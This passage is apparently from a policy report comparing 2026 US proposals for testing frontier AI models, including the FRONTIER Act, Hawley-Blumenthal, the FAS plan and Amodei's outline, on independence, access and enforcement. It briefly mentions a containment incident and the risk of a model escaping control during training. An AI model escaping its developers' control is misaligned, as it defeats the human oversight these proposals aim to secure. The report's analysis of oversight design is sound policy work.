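| Progress | Committee approval, 29–0 | Discussion draft | Referred to two committees |

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models during testing, following an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

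Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump signed his voluntary accord with AI executives on September 29.

### Proposals from outside Congress

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes working within Trump's June order instead of waiting for a new law. It objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

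The Federation proposes putting a model assessor between the developer and the agencies. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from existing federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early, since the order sets none.

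These research centers already have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical error in the NSA's work, but it is less clear that they would publicly challenge the agency over it.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had made a related criticism the day Trump signed the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, one researcher doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of new models. He wanted access standards for qualified outside evaluators, partly because a network of them could outlast any single order. Another pointed out that developers use their best models internally long before release and may never release some of them.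 The FRONTIER Act would cover this internal use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the other proposals focus on release, but a model that escapes control during training could do harm before anyone releases it.

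Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. But the same rules could stop Anthropic's own training runs, and Congress can exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, as in the FRONTIER Act.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would go further still. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine *Reason*. Unlike Commerce, a separate department would have no exports to promote, but it would be slow to set up. Congress has created only one cabinet department since the 1980s, Homeland Security, which it built largely from existing agencies.

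### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Every bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress begins, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and any earlier committee vote will no longer count.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new majority's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) described him as opposed to regulation. A modest charter for the center is therefore more likely to become law under Trump than a power to block training, even if the new majority would prefer that power.

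Since the elections, most of the activity has been calls for action. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress, and in early December Sanders repeated his call for a pause.

### The designs against the four conditions

The table compares how far each design would meet the four conditions of a credible test. It omits the Sanders-Casar bill, which is mainly about banning systems.

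| Design | Competence | Access | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | National laboratories | Compulsory | Testers work for the energy secretary | Can prevent release |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Center, with up to 15 specially paid experts | Voluntary | Director works for the commerce secretary | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed auditors and a larger center | Compulsory for auditors | Developers hire the auditors | Fines and court orders |
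| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessors | Compulsory for assessors | Developers hire the assessors | Emergency orders |
| Federation's October plan | Government-funded research centers | Voluntary | Free of developers, but funded by the Defense Department | None added |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Compulsory | Depends on who employs them | Can block training |

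The proposals are weakest on independence. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would make the testers independent of developers but leave them under a cabinet secretary. The two plans with licensed auditors would reduce the secretary's control over the findings but let developers pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this danger by requiring Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors are still independent of the industry.

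Another gap in the plans with licensed auditors is that the center would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model itself, even though private auditors would have a right to see inside the company. Without that permission, center staff who suspected that an auditor had missed something could only read the report and, under the Great American draft, demand another audit.

### Would a charter protect the center?

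Obernolte argues for a charter because the center has already changed its mission and name with the politics of the day. A law would help with some of this. A commerce secretary could not close the center or drop a duty set by Congress, and officials could not legally exclude its director from White House meetings on AI.

Obernolte's bill would have the secretary of commerce appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal. Such a charter would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed four days into the job. Congress had also created the Bureau of Standards by law, but a secretary of commerce still told its director, Allen Astin, to resign in 1953 over an accurate test.

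A charter also does little to ensure that the center publishes its evaluations. Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation, so a director who wanted to please the White House could lawfully publish nothing. The bill would also forbid the center to release information from a developer without that developer's consent. It is unclear whether this covers the center's own test results on a model the developer supplied. If it does, a company could block the release of unfavorable results.

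The FRONTIER Act would handle publication better because it would require large developers to publish redacted audit reports rather than rely on the center. State attorneys general could also ask to receive incident reports and could sue over violations. A hostile secretary could ignore a worrying audit but would find it much harder to stop others from acting on it.

### Would binding power cost NIST its access?

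Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, presented its lack of regulatory power as an advantage. The House Science Committee's bill would write that approach into law by denying the director any enforcement power and barring all governments from using information a developer had shared with the center to regulate the related activity.

This promise could have the strange effect of giving an outsider's phone call more weight in a government decision than a careful test. Suppose it had applied in June 2026, and the center had confirmed Amazon's report of a flaw in Fable 5 by testing a copy from Anthropic. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce must not use that result against it. Lutnick could still have acted on what Amazon told the Treasury, because that information did not come through the center.

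Lutnick's use of export law against Anthropic has already strained developers' trust. Clear rules on what officials may do with test results might reassure them more than a general statement that the center is not a regulator.

Amodei's outline is some evidence that a leading developer could accept binding government power. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but that does not mean they would accept a government veto over their training runs. The trust argument is strongest for frank technical exchanges, which are hard to compel by law.

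### Should one body test and enforce?

The 2024 Senate bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would each have one department examine a model and decide whether the developer may release it. This would be fast, and the people deciding would understand the evidence. The Food and Drug Administration similarly reviews the data on a new drug and decides whether a company may sell it.

The Federation of American Scientists takes the opposing view and criticizes the NSA. An agency that has restricted a model will want to defend its test, so a company will struggle to get a fair second review from the same staff. Congress accepted a similar argument in aviation in 1975, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department. The board investigates crashes but cannot issue rules.

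Separation has drawbacks too. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. Private assessors would also have their own conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies, which gave top grades to securities that later failed. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, which is a good deterrent. But the draft would weaken that deterrent by protecting auditors from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe happened.

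On balance, the case for separation is stronger, provided the enforcing body has enough experts of its own to understand a test result. The FRONTIER Act partly achieves this by having licensed assessors raise the alarm, the secretary decide, and a court review the decision. But the secretary who decides would also be responsible for promoting American AI exports. According to Axios, the news site NOTUS reported in June that the administration had held preliminary talks with OpenAI and other companies about taking shares in them. If those talks succeed, a secretary of commerce could have to decide whether to suspend a model from a company that the government partly owns, or from one of its competitors.
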